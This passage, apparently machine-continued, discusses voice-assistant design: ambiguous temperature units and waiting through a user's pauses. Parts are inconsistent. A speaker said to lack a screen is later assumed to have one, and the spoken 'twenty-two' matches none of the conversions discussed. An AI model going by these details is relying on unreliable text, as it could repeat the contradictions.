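Displaying both units matters because the speaker never said "Celsius". If they had meant 32 degrees Fahrenheit, the answer would have been 0 °C. If the assistant can't determine which unit the speaker meant, it could offer both conversions and let them choose.

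A smart speaker without a button or screen would have to wait through the user's pauses. A detector that uses words to judge whether the user has finished should be able to do this. If the device still cut the user off and they carried on talking, it could offer to wait longer in future.

The design would barely inconvenience someone who can say "convert 32 Celsius to Fahrenheit" without hesitating, because they would get an immediate answer and no extra questions. But it relies on people noticing errors. A speaker who is busy at the stove may not look at the screen, so hearing "twenty-two" would be their only warning.
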